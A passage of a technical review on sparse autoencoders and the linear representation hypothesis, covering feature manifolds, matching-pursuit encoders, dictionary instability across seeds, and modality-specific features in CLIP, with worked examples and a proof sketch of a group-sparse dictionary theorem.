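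Under Engels and colleagues' definition, a circle doesn't count as two ordinary features, even though two directions span the plane it lies in. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and breeds of dog, with one direction each, might be parts that never occur together. A day at angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). These aren't independent, because the first leaves at most two possible values for the second, and they don't exclude each other either. Both remain true however the plane is rotated. Intervention experiments also indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to add days and months.

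This is less damaging to the LRH than it sounds. Engels and colleagues reject the claim that every feature is a line, but they keep the claim that activations are sparse sums:

$$x=\sum_i V_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a short list of coordinates for feature i, and $V_i$ is a matrix with one column per coordinate. If every $V_i$ has a single column, this is the ordinary LRH. The model is still additive and sparse, but it represents some features with small subspaces instead of single directions.

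Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, asked whether the points between two days represent anything. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each day over a set of template sentences and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. When they moved an early-layer activation around this curve at constant speed, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They also tested whether the gaps represent time of day, because Engels and colleagues had reported that late hours shift a day towards the next one. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The activations also fell into seven clusters in ordinary web text.

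If the concept has seven discrete states, one direction per state describes it fairly well, and an SAE can supply those directions. The days still share a plane, so they aren't seven unrelated features. Other concepts may be more continuous than weekdays. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curves for age, temperature and colour in the same model, and the model's outputs changed smoothly as activations were moved between points on such curves. The paper reports smooth changes even between Wednesday and Thursday. The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement, because Gupta and colleagues saw a smoother response when they intervened close to the output.

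An SAE can reconstruct points on a curve without showing that they lie on a curve. For a circle of radius one and n evenly spaced dictionary directions, the worst reconstruction error with one active latent is sin²(π/n), which is 0.19 for seven directions and 0.02 for twenty. With two active latents, the error is zero, because every point on the circle is a weighted sum of its two neighbouring directions. Each latent then covers only an arc, and the reconstruction error doesn't show that the arcs are parts of the same circle.

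Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found something close to this in practice. They trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. The SAEs spread each curved concept over many more latents than the curve has dimensions. When the concept was calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so became active once a decade, while others carried information about the decade. Someone reading these latents one at a time would see separate detectors and miss that together they represent a timeline.

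### Hierarchical concepts and matching pursuit

The LRH usually includes the assumption that concept directions are nearly at right angles, so that each can be read with a dot product. This assumption fits hierarchies poorly, since "dog" and "wolf" have more in common than "dog" and "snow". *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) studies an arrangement in which concepts at different levels are at right angles, while concepts at the same level can overlap.

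Suppose an embedding is 1.0 × animal + 0.5 × dog + 0.3 × snow. Let "wolf" have a cosine of 0.8 with "dog", and let all other pairs be at right angles. An encoder that takes the dot product of the embedding with every direction at once gets 1.0 for animal, 0.5 for dog, 0.4 for wolf and 0.3 for snow. If it keeps only the three largest values (K = 3), it wrongly includes wolf and drops snow.

Matching pursuit, a classical algorithm that Costa and colleagues turned into an SAE encoder, works in steps instead:

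1. Set the residual equal to the embedding, minus the bias.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every dictionary direction, and pick the direction with the largest.
3. Add that dot product to the code, and subtract the direction's contribution from the residual.
4. Go back to step 2 until the budget is used up.

In the example, the first round removes animal. The second removes dog, which cuts the reading for wolf to 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0, so the third round picks snow. This works because, for a direction w of length one, the new residual is always at right angles to the direction just picked:

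$$w\cdot\big(r-(w\cdot r)\,w\big)=w\cdot r-w\cdot r=0$$

An extra round of matching pursuit also never increases the reconstruction error. In the earlier toy example of the dog in the snow at dusk, a third latent raised the one-pass encoder's error from 0.028 to 0.13, while matching pursuit lowers the error to 0.010.

A trained one-pass encoder has its own weights, so it could learn a row for wolf that doesn't respond to dog. But it can't do this for every pair once there are more latents than dimensions. The overlaps that need correcting depend on which concepts are present, and a single matrix multiplication followed by a cut-off can't adjust for this in general. Matching pursuit can, because each residual depends on the latents chosen earlier.

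Costa and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 20 known concepts: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged children with their parents. Matryoshka SAEs separated parents from children but distorted the relations between siblings. Matching pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the sibling relations when siblings had low to moderate overlap, but did worse when the overlap was high.

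On CLIP, SigLIP and two vision-only models, the matching pursuit SAE reconstructed the representations better than the other SAEs at equal sparsity. This is weaker evidence for hierarchy than the synthetic test, because a step-by-step search would probably improve reconstruction even with a flat dictionary. On CLIP embeddings of COCO images and captions, standard SAEs learned latents that mostly respond to one modality, while the matching pursuit SAE learned many that respond to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that the early steps remove modality-specific content, leaving a residual that is mostly shared. If so, the encoder is partly responsible for the single-modality latents in standard SAEs.

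The decoder still adds up a few directions, so none of this contradicts additivity or sparsity. Costa and colleagues note that the linear sum can hold even where a linear read-out fails. They warn that their SAE may suit flat or entangled concepts poorly, and they don't claim that it is superior in general.

### The geometry that an SAE assumes

An SAE returns a sparse code for any input, including noise. A random vector in 512 dimensions can be approximated from a dictionary of 8,192 random directions by picking the 32 with the largest dot products and fitting their weights. This explains more than a third of the vector's squared length, although the vector has no structure. Top-K SAEs explain about 80 per cent of the variance in CLIP embeddings, so those embeddings clearly have structure. But vectors concentrated in a few dimensions would also exceed the random baseline without being sparse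 sums of concepts.

The type of SAE also limits which concepts it can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out the region of space in which a latent can be active for each type of SAE, and therefore how concepts must be arranged for one latent to isolate one concept. They also designed an alternative SAE, SpaDE, whose latents respond to distance from a learned point.

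| Type of SAE | Region where a latent is active | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a plane | A plane separates each concept from the rest |
| Top-K | A set of pyramids around a direction | Angles separate the concepts, and all have the same dimension |
| SpaDE | A neighbourhood of a learned point | Distances separate the concepts |

They then built data that break these assumptions. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters close to the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected an outer cluster with a perfect F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 1, but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. SpaDE reached 1 on both. In another test, five clusters in 128 dimensions varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions respectively. Top-K SAEs explained 80 per cent of a cluster's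 variance only if K was larger than the number of directions in which the cluster varied, so no small K suited all five.

SpaDE also had the most specific latents on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, in a test with ten ImageNet classes. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that it is the best SAE. Their tests treat concepts as mutually exclusive clusters, whereas the LRH is about concepts that combine. But their results show that a concept may be missing from a dictionary because of the type of SAE and not the model, so a dictionary of neat directions is also partly a product of the method.

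### When an SAE can recover the true features

Even if the LRH is true and the embeddings are sparse sums, an SAE may get the features wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE that has no biases and whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. Each of n true features is zero with probability S, independently of the others, and a matrix W compresses them into fewer dimensions. If the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error, but the SAE's codes still differ from the true feature values.

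In one of their examples, three features have strengths (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), and the last two point in opposite directions. These two largely cancel, so the embedding is (0.5, 0.2) and the SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing. In another example, three directions point to the corners of a triangle, and the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0) for strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3).

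The SAE fails in the two examples for different reasons. In the opposite-pair case, no method could do better from the embedding alone, because (0.5, 0.2, 0) produces the same embedding and is sparser. In the triangle case, the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) would reproduce the embedding exactly, but the SAE does not find it because its encoder makes only one pass.

Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers the true features as S approaches 1, a condition they call extreme sparsity. With the number of features n fixed, this means two features are almost never active together. A code with 32 active latents out of 8,192 has S = 0.996, but S must exceed roughly 0.9999 before the average number of active features falls below one. On synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each latent mixed fewer true features as S increased. As a remedy, they give more weight in the loss to dimensions that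 seem to represent a single feature. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, this made another model's predictions of a latent's activations from a verbal summary 3.8 percentage points more accurate on average.

Dhimoïla and colleagues ran a similar test on synthetic pairs designed to match the similarity statistics of CLIP embeddings. Each embedding was a sum of 20 directions, some shared between the modalities. When the shared directions were identical in both modalities, a standard SAE scored 0.29 out of 1 for matching the true pattern of activations, and a version with an added penalty for mismatched codes scored 0.52. When the two modalities used somewhat different directions for the same concept, both SAEs scored about 0.82. All of these SAEs explained at least 99 per cent of the variance, so near-perfect reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary is right. Dhimoïla and colleagues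 attribute the problem to the general result that many different dictionaries can account for the same data unless one adds an assumption.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs trained from different random weights often learn different features. If the features existed independently of the SAE, retraining should give the same ones. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, shared only 30 per cent of their features. The pattern recurred across three language models and several types of SAE. Top-K SAEs were less stable than ReLU SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

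Part of the mismatch comes from short training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a feature as matched if its absolute cosine with some direction in the other dictionary is above 0.9. For SAEs with 16,384 latents, the share of features matched between seeds rose throughout training but was still only 20 per cent after 200 million activations. It was practically zero for SAEs trained repeatedly on a sample of only 12,288 activations. Any single percentage therefore depends on the training budget as well as the model.

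A better defence is that SAEs trained with different seeds find similar subspaces. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the subspace spanned by a group of features in one SAE closely approximates the corresponding subspace in another, even for features that have no individual match. On the circle, for example, two SAEs could each use five evenly spaced directions, with one set rotated by 36 degrees relative to the other. They would reconstruct the circle equally well and span the same plane, yet the best match between their directions would have a cosine of only 0.81. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues likewise attribute some of the instability to curved concepts that an SAE can divide in many equivalent ways. This defence supports the claim that embeddings have reproducible structure, but only by abandoning the claim that each latent is a concept.

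### Comparison with probes and simple steering vectors

If latents are a model's real concepts, they should help detect and change those concepts. For detection, the natural comparison is with a linear probe trained on labelled examples. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a plane, so it is itself a linear classifier. A probe can use any plane, so given enough labels, the best probe will be at least about as accurate as the best single latent of this kind. An SAE could have an advantage when labels are scarce, or when several latents together capture a shape that no plane can.

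Principal component analysis, a simple method that finds the directions of greatest variance, describes curved concepts more compactly than SAEs do. In experiments by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, a few principal components captured each curve, while the SAEs needed more latents. SpLiCE, another simple baseline, also did better than a learned dictionary on CLIP.

Steering means adding a vector to an activation to change the model's output. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues list weak and brittle steering with single latents among the known limitations of SAEs. They explain that a latent covering one patch of a curve pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. Simple differences between average activations can work well by comparison. Gupta and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for late and early hours, removed the part that lay in the weekday plane, and used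 the rest to shift the predicted hour by one to two hours. Moving the activation the same distance along the weekday curve had almost no effect.

These comparisons are a reason to prefer simpler tools when the concept is already known. They aren't evidence against the LRH, because probes and differences of averages are linear methods too. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label. For example, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues grouped latents by how they activate together and found a feature for measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text. Kaushik and colleagues combine the methods, using a dictionary to explain what their blonde-hair probe relies on.

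### Which objections apply to CLIP

CLIP pools each whole image or caption into one vector. The weekday and month circles, by contrast, come from intermediate layers of language models, whose later layers can use them for arithmetic. Image embeddings may also contain curves, for example for hue or viewing angle, but the dot product with a caption measures only one direction at a time. Sonthalia and colleagues found that the direction for "three" varies with the kind of image, which is a more direct problem for CLIP than the circles are.

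One of the failures that Hindupur and colleagues found in sparse autoencoders can't occur in CLIP. The difficult clusters in their data lay closer to the origin than the others, but CLIP's embeddings all have length one, and a plane can separate any round cluster on a sphere from the rest. Top-K autoencoders still have a problem, because they use the same number of features for every input, and a photograph of a crowded street presumably contains more concepts than one of a plain wall. The evidence on hierarchies is mixed, because Costa and colleagues tested matching pursuit on CLIP, but only their synthetic data had a known hierarchy to recover.

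The limits on recovering true features also apply to multimodal embeddings, because they follow from overlapping directions, which are not peculiar to language. The percentages for instability across seeds come from language models, but Dhimoïla and colleagues treat this instability as a general problem and cite *Archetypal SAE* (2025), a study of large vision models. The instability could be worse for pooled embeddings, because an SAE on CLIP may see far fewer distinct examples. CLIP supplies only one training vector per image or caption, while a language model supplies one per token. A count of shared features from a single training run could therefore change with a different seed.

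## Features that respond to one modality only, and how they are measured

An SAE trained on images and texts together tends to represent a photograph and its caption with different latents. Reports published in 2025 differed widely on the extent of this modality split. One group described most of CLIP's features as cross-modal, while another, which studied CLIP and three other models, concluded that almost all features respond to a single modality. The two groups used different measures, and the same dictionary can look mostly shared by one measure and mostly split by another.

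### First results on CLIP

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, introduced a modality dominance score that sorts CLIP's features into image-dominant, text-dominant and cross-modal ones. In the revised version, which Yan, Cui and colleagues published as *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2026), the score of feature d over M matched pairs is

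$$R_d=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|z^{\text{img}}_{i,d}|}{|z^{\text{img}}_{i,d}|+|z^{\text{txt}}_{i,d}|}$$

Yan and colleagues score each feature from 0, if only texts activate it, to 1, if only images do. They call a feature image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for all features, text-dominant if it is more than one standard deviation below, and cross-modal if it is in between. They scored the coordinates of CLIP embeddings and the latents of a Top-K SAE trained on both modalities.

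One image-dominant feature found by Yan and colleagues responds to repeating patterns, and another to blue, watery scenes. One text-dominant feature responds to captions about happy couples, and another to signs of strong emotion, such as the word "terrifying" and exclamation marks. The images that activate the emotion feature have no visible theme. Yan and colleagues think modality-specific features are useful and not a flaw in the alignment. They also observed more of them with methods that make features more monosemantic, including SAEs.

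Yan and colleagues checked the labels by deleting groups of CLIP coordinates and training classifiers on what remained. Deleting the 426 image-dominant coordinates reduced accuracy on images from 77.6 to 75.0 per cent, while deleting 426 random ones reduced it to 75.7. Deleting the 554 text-dominant coordinates reduced accuracy on texts from 71.3 to 68.3 per cent, while deleting random ones reduced it to 69.3. The labels therefore carry some information, but deleting coordinates by label reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point more than deleting random ones. Only 44 coordinates counted as cross-modal in this test, although Yan and colleagues elsewhere call cross-modal features the majority.

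Yan and colleagues set their cut-offs relative to the scores of the other features, which makes the size of each group hard to interpret. Suppose that 60 per cent of a dictionary's features respond only to images and score 1, while 40 per cent respond only to texts and score 0. The average score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so a feature would have to score above 1.09 to count as image-dominant. Scores can't exceed 1, so the rule labels every image-only feature as cross-modal. Across the four models they compared, the cross-modal share ranged from 34 to 82 per cent, but these figures don't show how many features both modalities use.

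In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained each Matryoshka SAE on CLIP embeddings of either images or captions. They named latents after the vocabulary words with the most similar text embeddings and validated over 120 of these names. In an SAE trained on images, a latent named "smile" was most active for photographs of smiling people and for captions about smiles. Some latents therefore respond to the same concept in both modalities even though the SAE was trained on only one. However, the naming procedure favours such latents because it requires a latent's dictionary direction to resemble a text embedding. The validated names also cover few of the thousands of latents in each SAE.

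Whole dictionaries also transferred between modalities. One image-trained SAE left 0.2 per cent of the variance unexplained on images and 2.6 per cent on captions. A text-trained one left 0.1 per cent unexplained on captions and 1.5 per cent on images, which is why Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend training on text if the SAE has to serve both modalities. But these codes were barely sparse, with more than 1,200 latents active at a time in a 768-dimensional space. With more active directions than dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct embeddings well even if its directions aren't meaningful in the new modality. The design also can't reveal whether latents would split by modality, because neither SAE was trained on images and texts together.

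### One-modality features in four models

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained on both modalities at once, using 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions for each of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. They compared five dictionary-learning methods: ReLU, JumpReLU, Top-K and BatchTopK SAEs, and Semi-NMF, an older matrix-factorisation method. All four SAEs reconstructed the embeddings better than Semi-NMF at equal sparsity. BatchTopK did slightly better than the others, so they used it for the rest of their analysis.

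For each latent, they then calculated the share of its activation that comes from images:

$$\text{ModalityScore}_i=\frac{E_{\text{img}}[z_i]}{E_{\text{img}}[z_i]+E_{\text{txt}}[z_i]}$$

Here $E_{\text{img}}[z_i]$ is the latent's average activation over all images, including those where it is zero. In every model, the scores cluster at 0 and 1, with some latents around 0.5. When Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each latent by its energy, meaning its average activation over the whole dataset, nearly all the weight was at the two ends. They conclude that almost all features are single-modality, but they published only histograms, with no cut-off for calling a feature single-modality and no count of the features that qualify.

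The energy-weighted result may also overstate how far concepts such as "dog" or "red" are split, because part of the measured split may be the modality gap itself. The equations for these SAEs contain no pre-encoding bias, so the latents have to reconstruct the average embedding of each modality. A latent that does this is active for most inputs of one modality and has very high energy. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the directions that best separate images from texts generally have very high energy.

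They also tested how much the dictionary depends on the random seed. They trained five SAEs with 4,096 latents on SigLIP 2 and paired up the directions of each two dictionaries so as to maximise the average cosine:

$$\text{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\ \frac1c\sum_{i=1}^{c}d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here c is the number of directions and π assigns each direction in one dictionary to a different direction in the other. Average stability was only 0.16, while two sets of 4,096 random directions would score about 0.13 in 768 dimensions, the size of SigLIP 2's base model. But when Papadimitriou and colleagues kept only the 512 latents with the most energy from each run, which account for about 99 per cent of the total activation, stability rose to 0.92. Some of the unstable features respond to rare things like yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, so they aren't necessarily meaningless, but another training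 run may not find them. A plain count of shared features gives each of these the same weight as a feature for "red".

Changing the mix of training data has a similar effect. Across seven mixtures, from five images per text to five texts per image, the more common modality got more features, while the high-energy features stayed much the same. Papadimitriou and colleagues judged this from two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries, so the evidence is weaker than that from the seed test.

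### Links between image and text features

If a photograph and its caption activate different latents, their embeddings can still be similar, because two latents can have overlapping directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues call such a pair of latents a bridge. They score latent i on the image side and latent j on the text side by multiplying how strongly the two are active together by the cosine between their directions:

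$$B_{ij}=E\big[z_i^{\text{img}}\,z_j^{\text{txt}}\big]\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

The average is over matched pairs, and the directions $w_i$ and $w_j$ have length one. A high BridgeScore requires both factors to be large. Adding up the scores of all pairs of latents gives

$$\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}=E\Big[\Big(\sum_i z_i^{\text{img}}w_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j z_j^{\text{txt}}w_j\Big)\Big]=E[\hat x\cdot\hat y]$$

The scores therefore divide up the average dot product between a reconstructed image and its reconstructed caption. The terms with i = j are the contributions of shared latents, and the rest come from overlaps between different latents. If a dictionary has no shared latents, all the similarity between matched inputs comes from these overlaps.

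The published examples look sensible. An image feature for surfboards has bridges to a cluster of related caption features, and a text feature for "banana" has bridges to image features for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut up. Others involve an activity, such as holding an umbrella, or a property, such as black and white. But Papadimitriou and colleagues don't report what share of features have a strong bridge. The score also doesn't correct for chance, so a latent active for nearly every image will be active together with every common text latent. Even a genuine bridge may arise either because the SAE learned one shared direction twice or because the two modalities use somewhat different directions for the same concept.

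Papadimitriou and colleagues give evidence that the SAE itself may make features look specific to one modality. They used each dictionary direction as a classifier, testing how well an embedding's dot product with that direction separates images from texts. Many directions did barely better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, even though most latents were active for only one modality. They attribute this mismatch to the step that selects which latents stay active, and call it the SAE projection effect.

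For example, suppose that the dot products with some direction average zero for both modalities, with a standard deviation of 1 for images and 1.5 for texts. If both are normally distributed, no single cut-off separates images from texts with more than 55 per cent accuracy. But if the latent is active only when the dot product exceeds 4, it is active for 0.38 per cent of texts and 0.003 per cent of images, or about 120 times as often for texts. Because a sparse code keeps only the extreme values, a small difference between the modalities becomes a nearly complete split.

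The classifier test doesn't prove that this is the cause, because it uses the dictionary directions, while the encoder's rows and offsets determine which latents are active. An encoder row could respond strongly to modality even if its dictionary direction doesn't.

### Fully split dictionaries

Kaushik and colleagues define the extreme case. A dictionary is modality-split if the codes of any two embeddings from different modalities have no active latent in common:

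$$\text{supp}(z^{(1)})\cap\text{supp}(z^{(2)})=\emptyset$$

The support, supp(z), is the set of nonzero latents. The definition covers all image–text pairs, including unmatched ones, so a single latent that is active for both a photograph and an unrelated caption violates it. It also covers every way of writing the embeddings as exact sparse sums over the dictionary, whereas an SAE returns only one approximate code per input. When the definition is applied to an SAE's actual codes, a fully split dictionary is one with no shared features.

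In a fully split dictionary, a photograph's code has a cosine similarity of zero with the code of every caption, including its own, so all classes tie and zero-shot classification fails. The original embeddings can still match well because their similarity includes the overlaps between dictionary directions, which comparing codes ignores.

### Monosemanticity scores

Another set of measures asks whether a latent stands for one concept. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a monosemanticity score for images. It takes a latent's activations on a large set of images, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and uses a separate encoder, DINOv2, to measure how similar the images are. With $\tilde a_n$ for the rescaled activation on image n and $s_{nm}$ for the cosine similarity of images n and m, the score is the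 weighted average

$$MS=\frac{\sum_{n\ne m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\ne m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

The equation Pach and colleagues published divides by the number of image pairs, N(N − 1), which would give a score close to zero to any latent that is active for only a few images. But they describe the score as a weighted average and report values up to 1.00, so they presumably divided by the total weight instead.

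To test the score against human judgement, people compared two sets of images and chose the one more focused on a single concept. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer matched the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 55.7 per cent, close to chance, when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5 per cent when they differed by more than 0.8. In CLIP's last layer, the best original coordinate scored 0.01. The best latent of a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.57 with as many latents as the layer has dimensions, and 1.00 with 64 times as many. These are maximum scores, so they don't show how a typical latent performs. The score also uses no text, so a latent that never responds to a caption can still get a perfect score.

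Kaushik and colleagues extended the score to two modalities. For modalities m and n, let $a_i^{(m)}$ be the latent's activation on input i of the first modality, $a_j^{(n)}$ its activation on input j of the second, and $S_{ij}$ the similarity of those inputs according to a separate multimodal encoder. Then

$$MMS(m,n)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_i^{(m)}a_j^{(n)}S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}a_i^{(m)}a_j^{(n)}}$$

The score is zero if the latent is never active for one of the modalities. It needs no matched pairs, because the encoder is used to determine which images and texts belong together. The score can also be computed within a single modality, where it is close to the one from Pach and colleagues. In the single-modality case, the published formula gives every pair a weight of zero, but the reported scores are positive, so it must have been meant to exclude only pairs of an input with itself.

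### A worked example

Suppose we have three photographs with matching captions: a dog in the snow, a dog on a beach, and a cactus. An SAE's three latents are active as follows.

| Latent | Snow photo | Beach photo | Cactus photo | Snow caption | Beach caption | Cactus caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| photo-dog | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| caption-dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| snow | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

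Suppose the photo-dog and caption-dog directions have a cosine of 0.5 and the snow direction is perpendicular to both. For the two-modality score, suppose the separate encoder gives 0.3 for image-text pairs that match in content and 0.1 for pairs that don't.

| Measure | photo-dog | caption-dog | snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active at least once for each modality | yes | no | yes |
| Share of activation from images | 0.94 | 0 | 0.5 |
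| Modality dominance score | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| BridgeScore with itself | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Two-modality monosemanticity | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The photo-dog latent counts as shared in the first row because of one weak response to the cactus caption, but 94 per cent of its activation comes from images (1.6/(1.6 + 0.1) = 0.94). It would therefore count as a one-modality feature with a cut-off of 0.9, but not with 0.95. The modality dominance score is less extreme because it averages the ratios for the three pairs, (1 + 1 + 0)/3, so the weak response counts as much as the strong ones. For the other two latents, the calculation has to skip pairs in which neither input activates the latent, because the ratio would be 0/0, which happens often with sparse codes.

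Only the snow latent is active in both a photograph and its own caption. It contributes 0.4 × 0.4/3 = 0.05 to the average dot product of the reconstructions, while the bridge from photo-dog to caption-dog contributes (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6)/3 × 0.5 = 0.19. For the beach pair, the reconstructed embeddings have a cosine of 0.5, but the codes have a cosine of zero. A retrieval test on the codes would therefore miss this match, even though the dictionary has two latents for dogs.

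The two-modality monosemanticity score measures whether the images and texts that activate a latent match in content, but not whether the latent responds to both modalities to a similar extent. If the photo-dog latent's weak response of 0.1 were to the beach caption instead of the cactus caption, the latent would score 0.3, the same as the snow latent. It would still score 0.3 if that response were only 0.001.

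### Counting shared features on COCO

Kaushik and colleagues counted a latent as active for a modality if at least one test input of that modality activated it. They trained a standard Top-K SAE with 8,192 latents on CLIP embeddings of COCO and tested it on 10,000 held-out pairs:

| Active for | Number of latents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 2,118 | 26% |
| Text only | 652 | 8% |
| Both | 5,364 | 65% |
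| Neither | 58 | 1% |

By this measure, about two thirds of the dictionary was shared without any group-sparse training. Papadimitriou and colleagues also trained on CLIP embeddings of COCO, yet described almost all features as single-modality. They used a different type of SAE and a smaller dictionary, but the two descriptions could both be true of the same dictionary, because a latent that gets 99 per cent of its activation from images still counts as shared by the first measure if one caption activates it.

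This criterion is easy to satisfy. With up to 32 active latents per input, the 10,000 images activate each latent about 39 times on average, and so do the 10,000 captions. If an image feature responds to one caption in 5,000 by accident, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one of 10,000 captions activates it. The number of shared latents can only rise as the test set grows, so counts from test sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

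The percentage of shared latents also depends on whether dead latents are counted. Kaushik and colleagues trained a standard SAE on AIMv2 embeddings of CC3M, a collection of web images with captions. Of its 12,288 latents, 2,152 (18 per cent) were shared and 9,673 were dead, so shared latents made up 82 per cent of the active ones. On SigLIP 2, with the same dictionary size and training data, shared latents made up 26 per cent of the dictionary and 46 per cent of the active latents. AIMv2 therefore has the higher percentage of shared latents only when dead latents are excluded.

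Measuring zero-shot accuracy requires no cut-off, because accuracy depends on how much the codes of images and texts overlap. With codes from the COCO-trained SAE, accuracy on ImageNet was 18.9 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for the original CLIP embeddings. Random guessing would give 0.1 per cent, so the dictionary is far from fully split between modalities. Some of the loss could come from COCO's narrow range of subjects, which includes few of ImageNet's animal species. Accuracy also fell from 91.6 to 54.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten everyday classes. COCO's narrow range is a less convincing explanation for that loss, because most of those classes are common in COCO.

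## The group-sparse autoencoder: theorem, loss and masking

Codes from a standard SAE classify ImageNet photographs far less accurately than the CLIP embeddings they come from. In *Learning multimodal dictionary decompositions with group-sparse autoencoders* (ICLR 2026), Kaushik and colleagues attribute this partly to training. They argue that wherever a fully split dictionary exists, one with shared directions exists too. They think training on reconstruction alone misses it because the reconstruction error doesn't depend on whether a photograph and its caption use the same latents. They say the split is "not exclusively" due to limitations of the LRH, so those limitations may still contribute. The paper presents an existence theorem and a training method meant to find the shared directions in practice.

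### Theorem 1 and its proof

The theorem is about n matched pairs of embeddings, all of length one, and makes two assumptions:

- Some number c > 0 exists such that every matched pair has a dot product greater than c.
- Some fully split dictionary with p directions reproduces all 2n embeddings exactly, with at most K active latents each and no negative weights.

Under the theorem's assumptions, there is a dictionary of p + n directions that gives every embedding an exact code with at most K + 1 active latents, and the two codes of every matched pair have a positive inner product.

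The proof deals with one pair at a time. Write the photograph's embedding as $x=\sum_{i\in I}a_iw_i$ and the caption's as $y=\sum_{j\in J}b_jw_j$, where the w are dictionary directions of length one. Because the dictionary is split, the sets I and J have no member in common. The similarity of the pair must therefore come entirely from overlaps between different directions:

$$x\cdot y=\sum_{i\in I}\sum_{j\in J}a_i\,b_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)>c$$

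The products $a_ib_j$ are positive and add up to $\|a\|_1\|b\|_1$, the sum of the photograph's weights times the sum of the caption's. If every cosine $w_i\cdot w_j$ were below $c/(\|a\|_1\|b\|_1)$, the double sum would be below c, which contradicts the first assumption. So there is at least one direction u on the photograph's side and one direction v on the caption's side with

$$\rho=u\cdot v\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\|a\|_1\|b\|_1}$$

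The next step is a Gram–Schmidt step, a standard way of making vectors perpendicular. It splits v into a part along u and a part at right angles to u:

$$v=\rho\,u+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;v_\perp$$

We now add $v_\perp$ to the dictionary. The caption's code can then replace v, which had weight $b_v$, with u at weight $\rho\,b_v$ and $v_\perp$ at weight $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,b_v$. This gives exactly the same embedding with one more active latent. The photograph's code is unchanged, but both codes now use u, so their inner product rises from zero to $\rho\,a_ub_v$. The dictionary still contains all its original directions, so all other embeddings keep their codes, and the same step works for the next pair.

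If x = (1, 0), y = (0.6, 0.8), and the dictionary consists of just these two directions, each embedding needs one latent. The codes share no latent, so their inner product is 0 even though x · y = 0.6. Subtracting from y its part along x leaves (0, 0.8), so the added direction is (0, 1). The caption's code becomes 0.6 on (1, 0) and 0.8 on (0, 1), and the inner product of the codes rises to 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, which in this example is the full similarity of the embeddings.

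### How much the theorem establishes

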